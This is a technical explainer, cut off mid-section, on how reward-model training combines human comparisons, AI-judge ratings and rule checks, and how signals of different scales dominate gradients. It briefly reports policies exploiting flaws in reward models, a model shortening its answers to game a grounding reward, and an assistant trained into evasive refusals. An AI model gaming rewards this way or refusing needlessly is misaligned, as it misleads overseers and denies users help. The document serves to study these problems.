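# Combining human, AI and rule-based oversight signals of different scales when training reward models

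## Human, AI and rule-based signals and where training combines them

Developers build a language-model assistant in two broad phases. Pre-training teaches a network to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then teaches the network to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody can write a formula for the score for most requests, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to supply it. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that predicts how good its overseers would find the answer. The language model trained to produce high-scoring answers is called the policy.

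An oversight signal is a judgement made by a person, another AI model or a short program that checks a rule. For example, a person might choose between two answers, an AI judge might rate an answer out of ten, and a program might return a pass or a fail. Because these signals come in different units, the one with the largest numbers or the widest spread can determine most of what the model learns, however important the developers meant it to be. How that happens depends first on where in training the developers combine the signals.

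### From judgements to a trained policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version of the usual training sequence. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two replies at each turn. In helpfulness tasks, they picked the better reply. In separate red-teaming sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as rewards. In one variant, they repeated the cycle roughly every week with fresh comparisons of the newest models' replies.

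The fitting step uses the preference loss, also known as the logistic or Bradley-Terry loss. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of answer A. The model's predicted probability that a labeller picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the loss on one comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the predicted probability is 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the gap nor the loss, so comparison data cannot determine the added constant. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models fitted to separate comparisons therefore have no shared zero. A 3.1 from a helpfulness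 model is not equivalent to a 3.1 from a safety model, and a score of 0 does not mean "neutral".

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result for sequential decisions. Even infinitely many noisy comparisons of complete episodes determine the episodes' total rewards only up to a common constant. Labellers can fix the constant only if they can also compare an episode with an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition, and crowdworkers who compare chatbot answers are not asked to do anything similar.

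The spread of the scores is better determined, though by something odd. Under the logistic model the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the labellers' choice, so a gap of 1 corresponds to labellers picking the better answer 73% of the time, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. It is the labellers' inconsistency that carries this information. Perfectly consistent labellers, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reveal only an order. On such data the preference loss keeps widening the gap until regularisation or the end of training stops it. So a reward model's spread reflects how reliably its labellers agreed, and how long it trained, much more than how much anyone cares about the quality in question. (The exact correspondence also needs labellers to err in just the way the logistic formula assumes, which real ones probably don't.)

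An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than the other answers sampled for the same prompt. It sets the direction and size of the policy's update: answers with a positive advantage become more likely, answers with a negative one less likely. In the version that DeepSeek's engineers give in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the policy writes 16 answers to each question,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

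Subtracting the mean cancels the arbitrary constant in the scores. The lack of a fixed zero is therefore harmless as long as training only compares answers to the same prompt, but it matters when someone sets a threshold on a score or takes the lower of two scores. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit of the total reward but doesn't put the signals that make up that total on a common scale.

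### What each signal measures, and how it goes wrong

Human comparisons have no numerical value until the preference loss converts them into one. They cost more than AI or rule-based signals, and feedback training typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. They are also noisy, partly by design. Anthropic's team, for example, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

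The labels also depend heavily on the question the workers answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a second Anthropic paper, traces the earlier assistant's habit of dodging sensitive questions to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. A reward model trained on those labels would have learned the same preference. For the paper's new evaluations, workers were told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The measured harmlessness gap between the helpful-only model and the helpful-and-harmless one was much smaller than before, and the authors suspect the new instruction was the reason.

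AI judges replace the human probability of preferring A with a model's estimate of it, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the matter statistically. Labels become far cheaper, and the survey reports results that match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. The unit is whatever the developer asks for: a rating, a probability, or the share of items met on a rubric (a checklist of what a good answer contains). The biases are fairly well known by now:

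- Judges favour an answer for its position or its length. To build helpfulness data for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek put each pair to its DeepSeek-V3 model four times in random order, averaged the verdicts, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the set, which came to 66,000 pairs.
- Small judges are lenient. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports this of models that a research group can host itself, and adds that rubric rewards push answers to grow longer.
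- Judges disagree about what is worth having. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked answers from a rubric-trained model above the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet on the very answers it ranked higher, the trained model met a criterion against redundancy at most 1% of the time, against 35–42% for the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rankings treated the extra completeness as worth the length; those of another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not.

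Asking one judge four times averages out its noise and the effect of position, but not leniency or a bias toward longer answers, which all four verdicts share.

Rule checks return pass or fail, take almost no compute to run once written, and give the same verdict every time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two common cases, in which a program compares a boxed mathematics answer with the known result or runs code against test cases. DeepSeek uses rules wherever it can because it considers them resistant to manipulation. Their errors come from how the rule is written. A correct answer in an unexpected format fails, and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives such false negatives as a reason to have a model compare some answers with a reference instead.

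A rule also covers only what it can express, and a similarly narrow reward can cause problems even when an AI judge does the scoring. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewarded one model solely for avoiding unsupported sentences. Within a few training steps, the model's answers became much shorter, because shorter answers contain fewer unsupported sentences. The paper had to add a simple length-and-format check, with a fixed penalty, that runs before any call to the judge.

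Ordinary multi-task learning also has to combine quantities on different scales, and many of the methods used for oversight signals come from that field. But rescaling human, AI and rule-based signals to a common spread doesn't correct a lenient judge or a badly worded rule. It also doesn't determine which signal should take priority when they disagree.

### A running example

A reward model can learn from human, AI and rule-based signals through a shared network with three outputs: a comparison score s, a predicted AI rating a, and a predicted probability p of passing the rule check. The outputs are separate because each loss interprets its input differently. For example, if an average AI rating of 6 were used as the score for passing the rule check, the σ function would convert it to a 99.8% chance of a pass.

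| Signal | Label | Loss on one example | Average loss of an uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | which of two answers is better | −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) | 0.69 (guessing 50–50) |
| AI rating | 1 to 10, mean 6, standard deviation 2 | (a − rating)² | 4 (always guessing 6) |
| Rule check | pass or fail, half of each | −log p for a pass, −log(1 − p) for a fail | 0.69 (guessing 50%) |

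Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses:

total loss = w_H × comparison loss + w_A × rating loss + w_R × check loss

where each w is a loss weight. With all three weights at 1, the AI ratings account for 4 of the 5.39 units of loss in the table, about 74%. If the rating output starts at 0 instead of 6, their initial loss is 40. And if someone asks the same judge for ratings on a scale ten times as wide, the 4 becomes 400 and the share rises above 99%, although the judge knows nothing it did not know before. A share of the loss is not yet a share of the update, which depends on gradients. Still, "equal weights" here plainly doesn't mean equal influence.

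### Mixing the labels inside one reward model

Constitutional AI is the standard published example of combining signals at the level of labels. Anthropic's team used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and took all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from an AI. For each harmlessness comparison, they showed a language model a conversation, two replies, and one of 16 written principles chosen at random, such as an instruction to pick the reply that a wise and ethical person would more likely give. They used the probabilities the model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. They then trained one reward model on the combined set.

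Every label is a comparison, so one preference loss works for all of them and there are no units to reconcile. Mixing also addresses a problem that Bai and colleagues reported in the earlier assistant paper. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. A model trained on both kinds of data learned when each applied, and larger models depended less on the exact proportions.

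One signal can still have more influence than the other in less visible ways, through the number of comparisons or the confidence of their labels. If every comparison weighs the same, the AI supplied 57% of the training signal. Confidence matters because, with a soft label such as 60% for reply A, the preference loss is smallest when the score gap between the replies equals the label's log-odds. That gap is about 0.4 for a 60% label and 1.4 for an 80% label. For a plain human choice, entered as 100%, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without limit. When the AI judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities came out near 0 or 1, and the resulting policies gave more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than clamping them to between 20% and 80%. The clamp was a fix for overconfidence, but it also rescaled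 the AI signal relative to the human one.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But overtrained policies answered harmful prompts harshly or added boilerplate reassurance to most of their replies. The balance between the two goals is also built into the fitted network, so adjusting it later means changing the data or the weighting and fitting again. A low score doesn't show whether helpfulness or harmlessness pulled it down.

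Researchers still mix labels this way. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before its verdict, on 60,000 preference pairs. Of these, 12,000 include critiques written by people. The other 48,000, from six collections that include code, mathematics and safety data, record only which answer was preferred. The statistical survey cites 2026 theoretical work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, which is close to the situation of most developers. That work establishes guarantees for recovering human-aligned preferences.

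### Adding separate scores into one reward

The alternative is to keep a scorer for each signal and combine their outputs when the policy trains. The second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 has a published formula of this kind:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward.

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek's reward is the sum of two equally weighted rule checks, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. For general requests, it is a reward model's score plus a format reward. In both cases, DeepSeek adds a language reward to discourage the model from mixing English with Chinese. This reward is the proportion of words in the model's written reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek used it despite a slight loss of performance in its own tests, because readers prefer text in one language.

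Each answer receives only some of the rewards in the formula, because a prompt is either a reasoning problem or a general request. Each general request belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only that set's reward model scores the answer. DeepSeek therefore never has to specify how much helpfulness offsets how much harm in a single answer. The helpfulness model learned from AI-judged pairs, while the safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer marked "safe" or "unsafe" on its own. On a general request, the formula adds the reward model's score, which has no natural zero or unit, to a language share between 0 and 1. Both have a coefficient of one, but their influence also depends on how much they vary. If the helpfulness scores across the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 and the language shares have one of 0.05, helpfulness varies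 forty times as much and will determine nearly every advantage.

DeepSeek also limited the influence of the reward models by using general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the policy learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. For the same reason, DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning problems.

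Separate scores have real practical advantages. Developers can test each scorer by itself, replace it, and change a coefficient without refitting anything. Meta's Llama 2 kept one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards add rule scores to a helpfulness score. When the parts have natural bounds, the exchange rate is even legible. The co-scientist researchers reward the share of rubric items that an answer satisfies, minus 1 if it runs over 750 words or lacks the required tags. Breaking the format therefore costs exactly as much as failing the whole rubric, and anyone can see that from the formula. (The initial model already kept to the format in more than 99% of cases, so the penalty mostly guards against drift.)

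*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses all three kinds of signal to train a model that writes rubrics for judging long research reports. The reward combines a format rule, an AI judge's score for the rubric, and a preference check on whether the rubric ranks two reports as human annotators did. The paper describes the AI judge's score as auxiliary and the preference check as the only part based directly on people's comparisons of reports. Whether the preference check also has the most influence on training depends on the numerical values each part contributes to the reward.

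### Sending different signals to different prompts and stages

A developer can also avoid most of the arithmetic of combining signals by using a separate signal for each kind of task. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a general stage of reinforcement learning that uses rules, human feedback and AI feedback and divides them by task. For function calls, a rule gives 1 if the call has the right format and matches the reference call in every field, and 0 otherwise. Instruction-following prompts, which cover 151 minor types of constraint, use deterministic rules together with a trained reward model and a critique model. About 5,000 broader prompts use a reward model fitted to human preferences and an AI judge with rubrics, and Z.ai merges the two. The developers therefore still have to combine different kinds of scores within a single category.

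When only one signal scores each prompt, differences in scale matter little. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores cancels the signal's unit, so the same ratings expressed out of 10 or out of 100 produce the same advantages. Unit test results and a judge's ratings of poems therefore don't need to be converted to a common scale. Using each signal only where it is reliable also improves accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 follow this logic, using rules where a program can verify the answer and models elsewhere.

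Each signal's influence then depends on how many prompts it gets and in what order the signals are used. Faults such as excessive repetition and language mixing often appear in fewer than 1% of outputs, so penalizing them within the general tasks was an inefficient way to train the model to avoid them. Z.ai therefore collected prompts likely to provoke these faults and trained on those prompts, which gave the penalty more influence by making it apply more often.

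*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on the next generation, describes separate training stages for reasoning, agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools) and general behaviour. Z.ai acknowledges that each stage can erode what the model learned in earlier ones, so it adds a final distillation stage in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of its own earlier checkpoints. The general stage combines rule checks, trained reward models and generative judges. Z.ai describes the trained reward models as less noisy than the generative judges but easier for a policy to exploit. A weight that suits one of these signals on a batch with little noise may not suit it on a noisier batch.

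DeepSeek has gone furthest in separating the signals. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped the conventional scalar reward model. Rules or test cases score what a program can verify, and a generative judge guided by rubrics scores the rest. The policy serves as the judge and is also trained to judge by reinforcement learning, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek trains a specialist for each domain, then merges more than ten of them by distillation, which replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of its previous pipeline. The merging loss is a weighted sum of divergences, each measuring how far the student's output probabilities are from one specialist's. Unlike rewards, these divergences share a unit. DeepSeek says the method practically avoids the loss of performance that is common in mixed reinforcement learning. The signals' original scales can still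 affect how far each specialist moved during its own training, but the merging step doesn't add the signals together.

### What developers disclose about the weights

DeepSeek-R1 is unusually open about how it weights its signals. It sums the rewards without coefficients and states that accuracy and format count equally. The co-scientist paper gives its reward as a complete formula. Constitutional AI and EnGRICH give the number of examples of each kind, which shows how often each signal is used but not how strongly each example affects training.

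Reports on the large 2026 pipelines are vaguer about how signals are weighted. DeepSeek-V4's merging formula includes a weight for each specialist, "typically determined by the relative importance of the expert", but the post-training section doesn't give the values. GLM-5's section on general reinforcement learning explains why Z.ai combines three types of reward but doesn't give their proportions, and neither does the same section in GLM-4.5. For prompts where these models' signals are added together, outsiders cannot determine which signal had the most influence.

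## How to tell whether one signal dominates

The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and plain gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When the loss is a weighted sum of separate losses, one for each signal, its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. One signal dominates when its weighted gradient makes up most of that sum.

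### Dominance in a sum of losses

Suppose the rating output in the running example starts by predicting 0 for every answer. The AI ratings' loss is then 6² + 2² = 40, while the other two signals each have a loss of 0.69, so the ratings account for about 97% of the total loss.

The gradients also differ in size. When the model's outputs are still near 0, the squared error for an answer rated 6 has a gradient of about 2 × 6 = 12 with respect to the predicted rating. The comparison loss has a gradient of about 0.5 with respect to the score gap, and the check loss has a gradient of about 0.5 with respect to the input to its σ function. Backpropagation multiplies each gradient by how strongly its output depends on the shared features before passing it to the shared parameters. If the outputs start with weights of similar size, the ratio of 24 to 1 roughly carries over.

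Of the 40 units of loss, 36 come from the distance between 0 and the average rating. That part says nothing about which answers are better, and the network could remove it by learning a single constant. Subtracting 6 from every rating before training removes it at once. Dividing the raw ratings by 10 shrinks the loss even more, but leaves the offset in place:

| How the ratings enter the loss | Initial loss | Share of total loss | Typical gradient on the output (others: 0.5) |
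|---|---|---|---|
| As given, 1 to 10 | 40 | 97% | 12.6 |
| Minus 6 | 4 | 74% | 4 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.4 | 22% | 1.3 |
| Minus 6, then divided by 2 | 1 | 42% | 2 |

(The typical gradient is the root mean square over all answers, which is why the first row has 12.6 and not 12.)

The third row shows why the share of the loss is a poor measure of dominance. After the division by 10, the ratings account for less of the total loss than either other signal, yet their gradient is still about two and a half times as large. This happens because squaring an error below 1 makes it smaller, while the gradient is twice the error. Noise also distorts the share. If half the variance in the ratings is noise that no model can predict, the rating loss can never fall below 2. Its share would then grow as the other losses fell, even though the model had nothing left to learn from the ratings.

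*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives a high starting loss as a reason to start a preference-based reward model from one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a low squared error on individual scores keeps the error in predicted preferences low, up to a constant factor, but this bound doesn't make one unit of squared error equivalent to one unit of preference loss.

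### Dominance in a sum of rewards

The average level of each score does not affect advantages, so when developers add scores into a reward, only the spreads matter. If they add two independent scores with standard deviations of 3 and 0.3, using equal weights, the total has a variance of 9 + 0.09 = 9.09 and a standard deviation of 3.015. The first score's correlation with the total is 3 / 3.015 = 0.995, and the second's is 0.3 / 3.015 = 0.10.

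If a reward adds two scores with a weight of 1 each, and their standard deviations are 3 and 0.3, the first score has much more influence. An answer that is one standard deviation better on the second score gains 0.3, but loses that gain if it is a tenth of a standard deviation worse on the first. When the scores are independent, each score's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation, so the second would need a weight of 10 to match the first.

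A signal's influence on the policy depends on how much its scores vary among answers to the same prompt. A safety score might differ widely between harmful and harmless prompts but be nearly the same for all 16 answers to any one prompt. Its standard deviation over the whole dataset would be large, but it would have almost no effect on the policy.

### What the Adam optimiser cancels, and what it doesn't

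Large networks usually train with Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, describe the method as invariant to rescaling of the gradients, and it would be easy to conclude that Adam takes care of signals on different scales. It does so only for the loss as a whole. For each parameter Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares, and takes

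step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If someone multiplies the whole loss by 10, both m and √v grow tenfold and the step stays the same.

Suppose the comparison loss pushes a shared parameter up by a steady 0.5 and the rating loss pushes it down by a steady 12. The sum is 11.5 downward, and Adam lowers the parameter by about one learning rate. If only the rating loss is multiplied by 1/10, the sum is 0.7 downward and the step is the same. If it is multiplied by 1/100 instead, the sum is 0.38 upward and Adam raises the parameter. Adam standardises the length of the step here, but the relative scale of the two losses still determines its direction.

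Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, explain when Adam cancels a constant scale on a loss. It does so for the parameters of a single output, because their gradients come from only one loss. Shared parameters receive the sum of the gradients from all the losses, so rescaling one loss still affects their updates. The team tested this on a small network with two shared layers and two outputs that predicted the same quantity in different units. With the shared layers frozen, rescaling the losses left Adam's updates to the outputs unchanged but changed those of plain gradient descent in proportion. When the shared layers were also trained, rescaling affected Adam too.

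In the running example, lowering w_A therefore barely changes how fast the rating output itself learns. It mainly reduces the influence of the ratings on the shared network, which is usually what a developer wants. But the derivation assumes a constant scale. If the loss weights change during training, the running averages still contain gradients scaled by the old weights, so the cancellation is incomplete.

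Elich and colleagues recovered full invariance by giving each task its own Adam optimiser. *AdaTask* (2022) and *MTAdam* (2020) use the same idea, keeping separate running averages for each task or loss term, which means storing more of them. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that scaling one task's gradients has no effect when each task has its own optimiser. Separate optimisers therefore remove the effect of deliberate loss weights as well as accidental differences in scale, so developers have to set priorities through a separate learning rate for each task.

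### Other causes that look like a difference in scale

The simplest reason for one signal to dominate is that it has more examples. If a batch contains 900 AI ratings and 100 human comparisons, and the loss is an average over all 1,000, the ratings have nine times the weight before any difference in scale is counted. The ratings' share of the gradient will then be larger per batch than per example, which identifies quantity as the cause.

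In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) sampled every task with equal probability to remove the effect of sampling frequency. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming, arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, and separately on three mathematics datasets of varying difficulty. Every task used automatically verified answers and normalised advantages, so the rewards had no obvious mismatch of units. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm (the squared length of the gradient) for programming was still up to 15 times that for mathematics. Among the mathematics datasets, the squared norm for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, meaning its gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long.

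Larger gradients didn't mean more learning. Programming had among the smallest improvements in training reward, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks in proportion to their gradients, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. They found that advantages, training rewards, and the lengths of prompts and answers didn't explain the differences between tasks, and they attributed those differences to something inherent in the tasks. Converting every oversight score to the same unit may therefore still leave one signal with a much larger gradient than the others.

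A signal that is easy to learn can also look dominant for a while. Models tend to learn it first, and its gradient usually shrinks as they do. If the imbalance fades without intervention, rescaling probably isn't the remedy.

Conversely, a signal can seem dominant because another has saturated, meaning that it scores every answer to a prompt the same. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that if every answer to a prompt passes a format check, the check adds exactly zero to the advantages for that prompt. The same happens when every answer fails. The other rewards then determine the whole update even if nothing is wrong with their scale, and raising the weight on the check has no effect because its contribution stays at zero. The format penalty in the co-scientist work must often have added nothing in this way, since the model hardly ever broke the format.

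Correlation is the hardest cause to notice. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, start from the standard formula for the variance of a weighted sum:

variance of total = Σ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ), with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

Scores that rise and fall together reinforce one another when they are added. Suppose a developer wants three scores to contribute a third each, so standardises them and adds them with equal weights. Two come from AI judges that both favour long answers, and these two correlate at 0.8. The third comes from human comparisons and is independent of both. The total variance is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. Each judge accounts for 1.8 of it (39%), and the human signal accounts for 1 (22%).

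People who build league tables and performance indices have long known this problem. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, and standardises all three scores. Teaching and administration still have more influence than publications because they correlate with each other. Beauducel and Kock show the same with simulated data. They gave two of five indicators double weight, which should have made each contribute four times as much variance as each of the others. This happened when the correlations between indicators were nearly uniform, but not when they varied widely.

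A weak correlation can also produce a larger covariance than a strong one if one of the scores has a large scale. For example, a correlation of 0.1 between scores with standard deviations of 3 and 0.3 gives a covariance of 0.09, while a correlation of 0.9 between two scores that both have a standard deviation of 0.3 gives 0.081. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reports a case of this in policy training, where a weak correlation involving a large-scale reward affected the advantages more than a strong correlation between two smaller-scale rewards.

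### What to log

Four readings separate most of these cases. Developers should take each one per signal, alongside the number of examples that carried the signal.

| Reading | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, before and after weighting | Whether the model is still learning the signal | Depends on units, offsets and unpredictable noise |
| Spread of the weighted score among answers to one prompt | Influence on the advantages | Leaves out correlations with other scores |
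| Gradient norm on the shared parameters | How strongly the signal alone would move the shared network | A large norm need not mean much learning |
| Cosine between two signals' gradients | Whether they agree (near 1), are unrelated (near 0) or conflict (below 0) | Ordinary variation between examples also produces negative values |

For summed rewards, the second reading can be made exact. Each signal's share is the covariance of its weighted score with the total, divided by the variance of the total, and the shares add up to 100%. *CorrGRPO* proves that the underlying decomposition holds in every finite group of sampled answers, so the shares can be computed directly from the training logs. If a signal's share is negative, the other signals usually outweigh it.

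Gradients take more work to measure. On a fixed batch that contains examples of every signal, a developer back-propagates one weighted loss at a time, records its gradient on the shared parameters, and then compares the gradients. The measurement should exclude each output's own parameters, since Adam cancels constant scales there anyway. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Analysis of Multi-Task Learning Efficiency*, object to the amount of computation, because each signal needs its own backward pass through the whole shared network. Measuring only every few hundred steps keeps the added computation tolerable.

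Measuring only at the last shared layer takes less computation than the full measurement. Mao and colleagues tried this shortcut in eight training methods for vision networks. Two methods improved on every measure, but three did markedly worse. The study tested training rather than monitoring, but its results are a reason to compare the last-layer reading with the full one before trusting it.

Norm and cosine belong together. Write g₁ for the gradient of a small signal and g₂ for that of a large one. A small step of plain gradient descent on their sum changes the small signal's loss by approximately

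−learning rate × (‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂).

With norms of 0.5 and 12, the bracket is 0.25 + 6 × cosine, which turns negative once the cosine drops below about −0.04, so even a slight conflict makes the small signal's loss rise. With equal norms, the bracket can't turn negative because the cosine can't go below −1, so the loss would rise only if the combined step were too long for this approximation to hold. A mild conflict that would be harmless between balanced signals may therefore ruin a rule check with a tiny gradient.

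A negative cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline. Elich and colleagues measured gradients on three vision datasets and found no consistent evidence that gradients from different tasks conflict in direction more than gradients from different examples of the same task. In every setting they tried, differences in gradient size distinguished multi-task training more clearly than differences in direction did. The comparison is easy to repeat for oversight signals by splitting one signal's examples at random and using the cosine between the two halves' gradients as the baseline.

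None of these readings predicts quality very well. Mao and colleagues ranked training methods by how similar the tasks' gradients were, in direction and in size, and again by test performance. The rankings agreed on between 50% and 73% of pairs of methods, where chance gives 50%, even after any ranking that pointed the wrong way was reversed. Gradient logs can locate an imbalance, but finding out whether it affects quality takes a second training run with only the suspect signal rescaled.

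### A gradient probe with two rewards

In *Two is better than one* (May 2026), Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and these solutions earned two rewards. One was the fraction that reached the same final answer, plus a small bonus for format. The other, self-certainty, measured how confidently the model chose each word. The agreement fraction lies between 0 and 1, while self-certainty depends on the size of the vocabulary and varied far more.

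The researchers compared two ways of computing the advantage, with equal weights on the rewards and the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds. The first added the raw rewards and then normalised the total. The second, following *GDPO* (2026), normalised each reward within its group of seven before adding. At every step, they also split the policy loss into one part per reward and measured each part's gradient with respect to the log-probabilities of the words the model had written. This takes much less computation than backpropagating through the network. They argue that the remaining calculation is the same for both rewards, so a gap between these gradients should carry over approximately to the parameter gradients.

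With the raw sum, the self-certainty gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement gradient throughout training. With separate normalisation, the two were similar in size, and the agreement gradient was slightly larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the separately normalised run peaked at 73.0% accuracy and the raw-sum run at 69.4%. By step 280, their accuracies were 67.2% and 46.5%. The separately normalised run also did better on two other benchmarks.

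The accuracy result is stronger evidence than the probe. Both rewards multiply the same log-probabilities, so the ratio of the two gradients largely follows from the ratio of the two spreads. The probe confirms that the arithmetic applies in a real run, but it shows little about what happens deeper in the network and didn't record whether the gradients conflicted. The control is also imperfect. Joarder and colleagues say that both versions give advantages with a standard deviation of about 1, but the average of two standardised scores has a standard deviation of about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated. Adam would compensate for most of that difference, but not for its effect on the balance between the rewards and the penalties in the same loss.

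These rewards also measured only the model's own behaviour, and no human, AI judge or rule checked whether its answers were right. Training on either self-certainty or agreement alone eventually reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero, so letting one reward dominate the other was especially harmful here. Dominance by a reliable signal might have done much less damage.

Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) report a smaller benefit in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. They used rewards for correctness, format and brevity to train models to answer questions about images, and normalising each reward separately raised accuracy by about 2% on average. The rewards all lay between 0 and 1 already, which probably left less imbalance to correct.

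## Weighting the losses when one reward model learns from several kinds of label

If one signal dominates a reward model's training, the obvious remedy is to change the loss weights w_H, w_A and w_R. A developer can find suitable weights by trial, which takes many training runs, or derive them from how noisy each kind of label is. Deriving them takes fewer runs but assumes that the labels differ only in their noise, which is often untrue of labels from AI judges.

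### Finding fixed weights by a sweep

A sweep trains the same reward model several times with different weights and compares the results on held-out labels. Bai and colleagues ran an early sweep for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They had fewer harmlessness comparisons than helpfulness comparisons, so they multiplied the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

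Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data, which Bai and colleagues varied in steps of 10% while keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. They suggest that a reward model may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. If so, the weight matters most when the model can't distinguish the two kinds of conversation.

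Both signals in these experiments were human comparisons trained with the same loss, so their units already matched and a range of 1 to 10 was reasonable. In the running example, the gradient from the raw AI ratings is initially about 25 times as large as the gradient from the human comparisons. Weighting the AI-rating loss by about 0.04 would balance the two at first, and a weight of about 0.13 would balance them once the network has learned the average rating. A sweep from 1 to 10 would miss both values, so the developer should standardise the ratings first or search over several powers of ten.

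The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of weights. Adam cancels the overall scale of the loss, so only the ratios between weights matter. Three weights have two independent ratios, and trying five values for each still takes 25 runs. Small models need less compute per run, but Anthropic's results suggest that a poor weight harms them more than it harms large models, and the best weight for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

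A sweep also produces a trade-off, and the developer has to choose a point on it. They can pick the weights that best predict held-out human comparisons, in which case human labels determine the choice. If they instead pick the weights with the best average accuracy over all three signals, an AI judge's preferences count for a third of the decision, which the developer may not have intended.

### Treating each label as noisy evidence

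The statistical alternative assumes that every label is a noisy reading of one underlying reward, r. A rating y equals r plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the negative log-likelihood of one rating is

(y − r)² / (2τ²) + log τ + constant.

If the errors are also independent, the probability of a set of labels is the product of their separate probabilities, so the negative log-likelihoods add up to a total loss. The weights follow from this sum without trial and error. A squared error gets a weight of 1/(2τ²), so a judge whose noise τ is twice as large gets a quarter of the weight. Statisticians call this precision weighting, where precision means 1/τ².

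Comparisons fit into the same sum if the preference loss includes a coefficient β:

−log σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

A large β means that labellers almost always choose the better answer, and β = 0 means that they choose at random. With only one kind of label, β is redundant because the network can compensate by rescaling its scores. It matters when several kinds of label share a single score. If experts have a β of 2 and crowdworkers a β of 0.5, then for two answers whose rewards differ by 1, experts pick the better one 88% of the time and crowdworkers 62%. Using β = 1 for both groups would treat the crowdworkers' choices as stronger evidence than they are, and the experts' as weaker.

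In practice, nobody knows τ in advance. Kendall and colleagues proposed in 2018 that vision networks with several tasks should learn it during training, a method known as uncertainty weighting. For a signal with average loss L, training minimises

L / (2τ²) + log τ.

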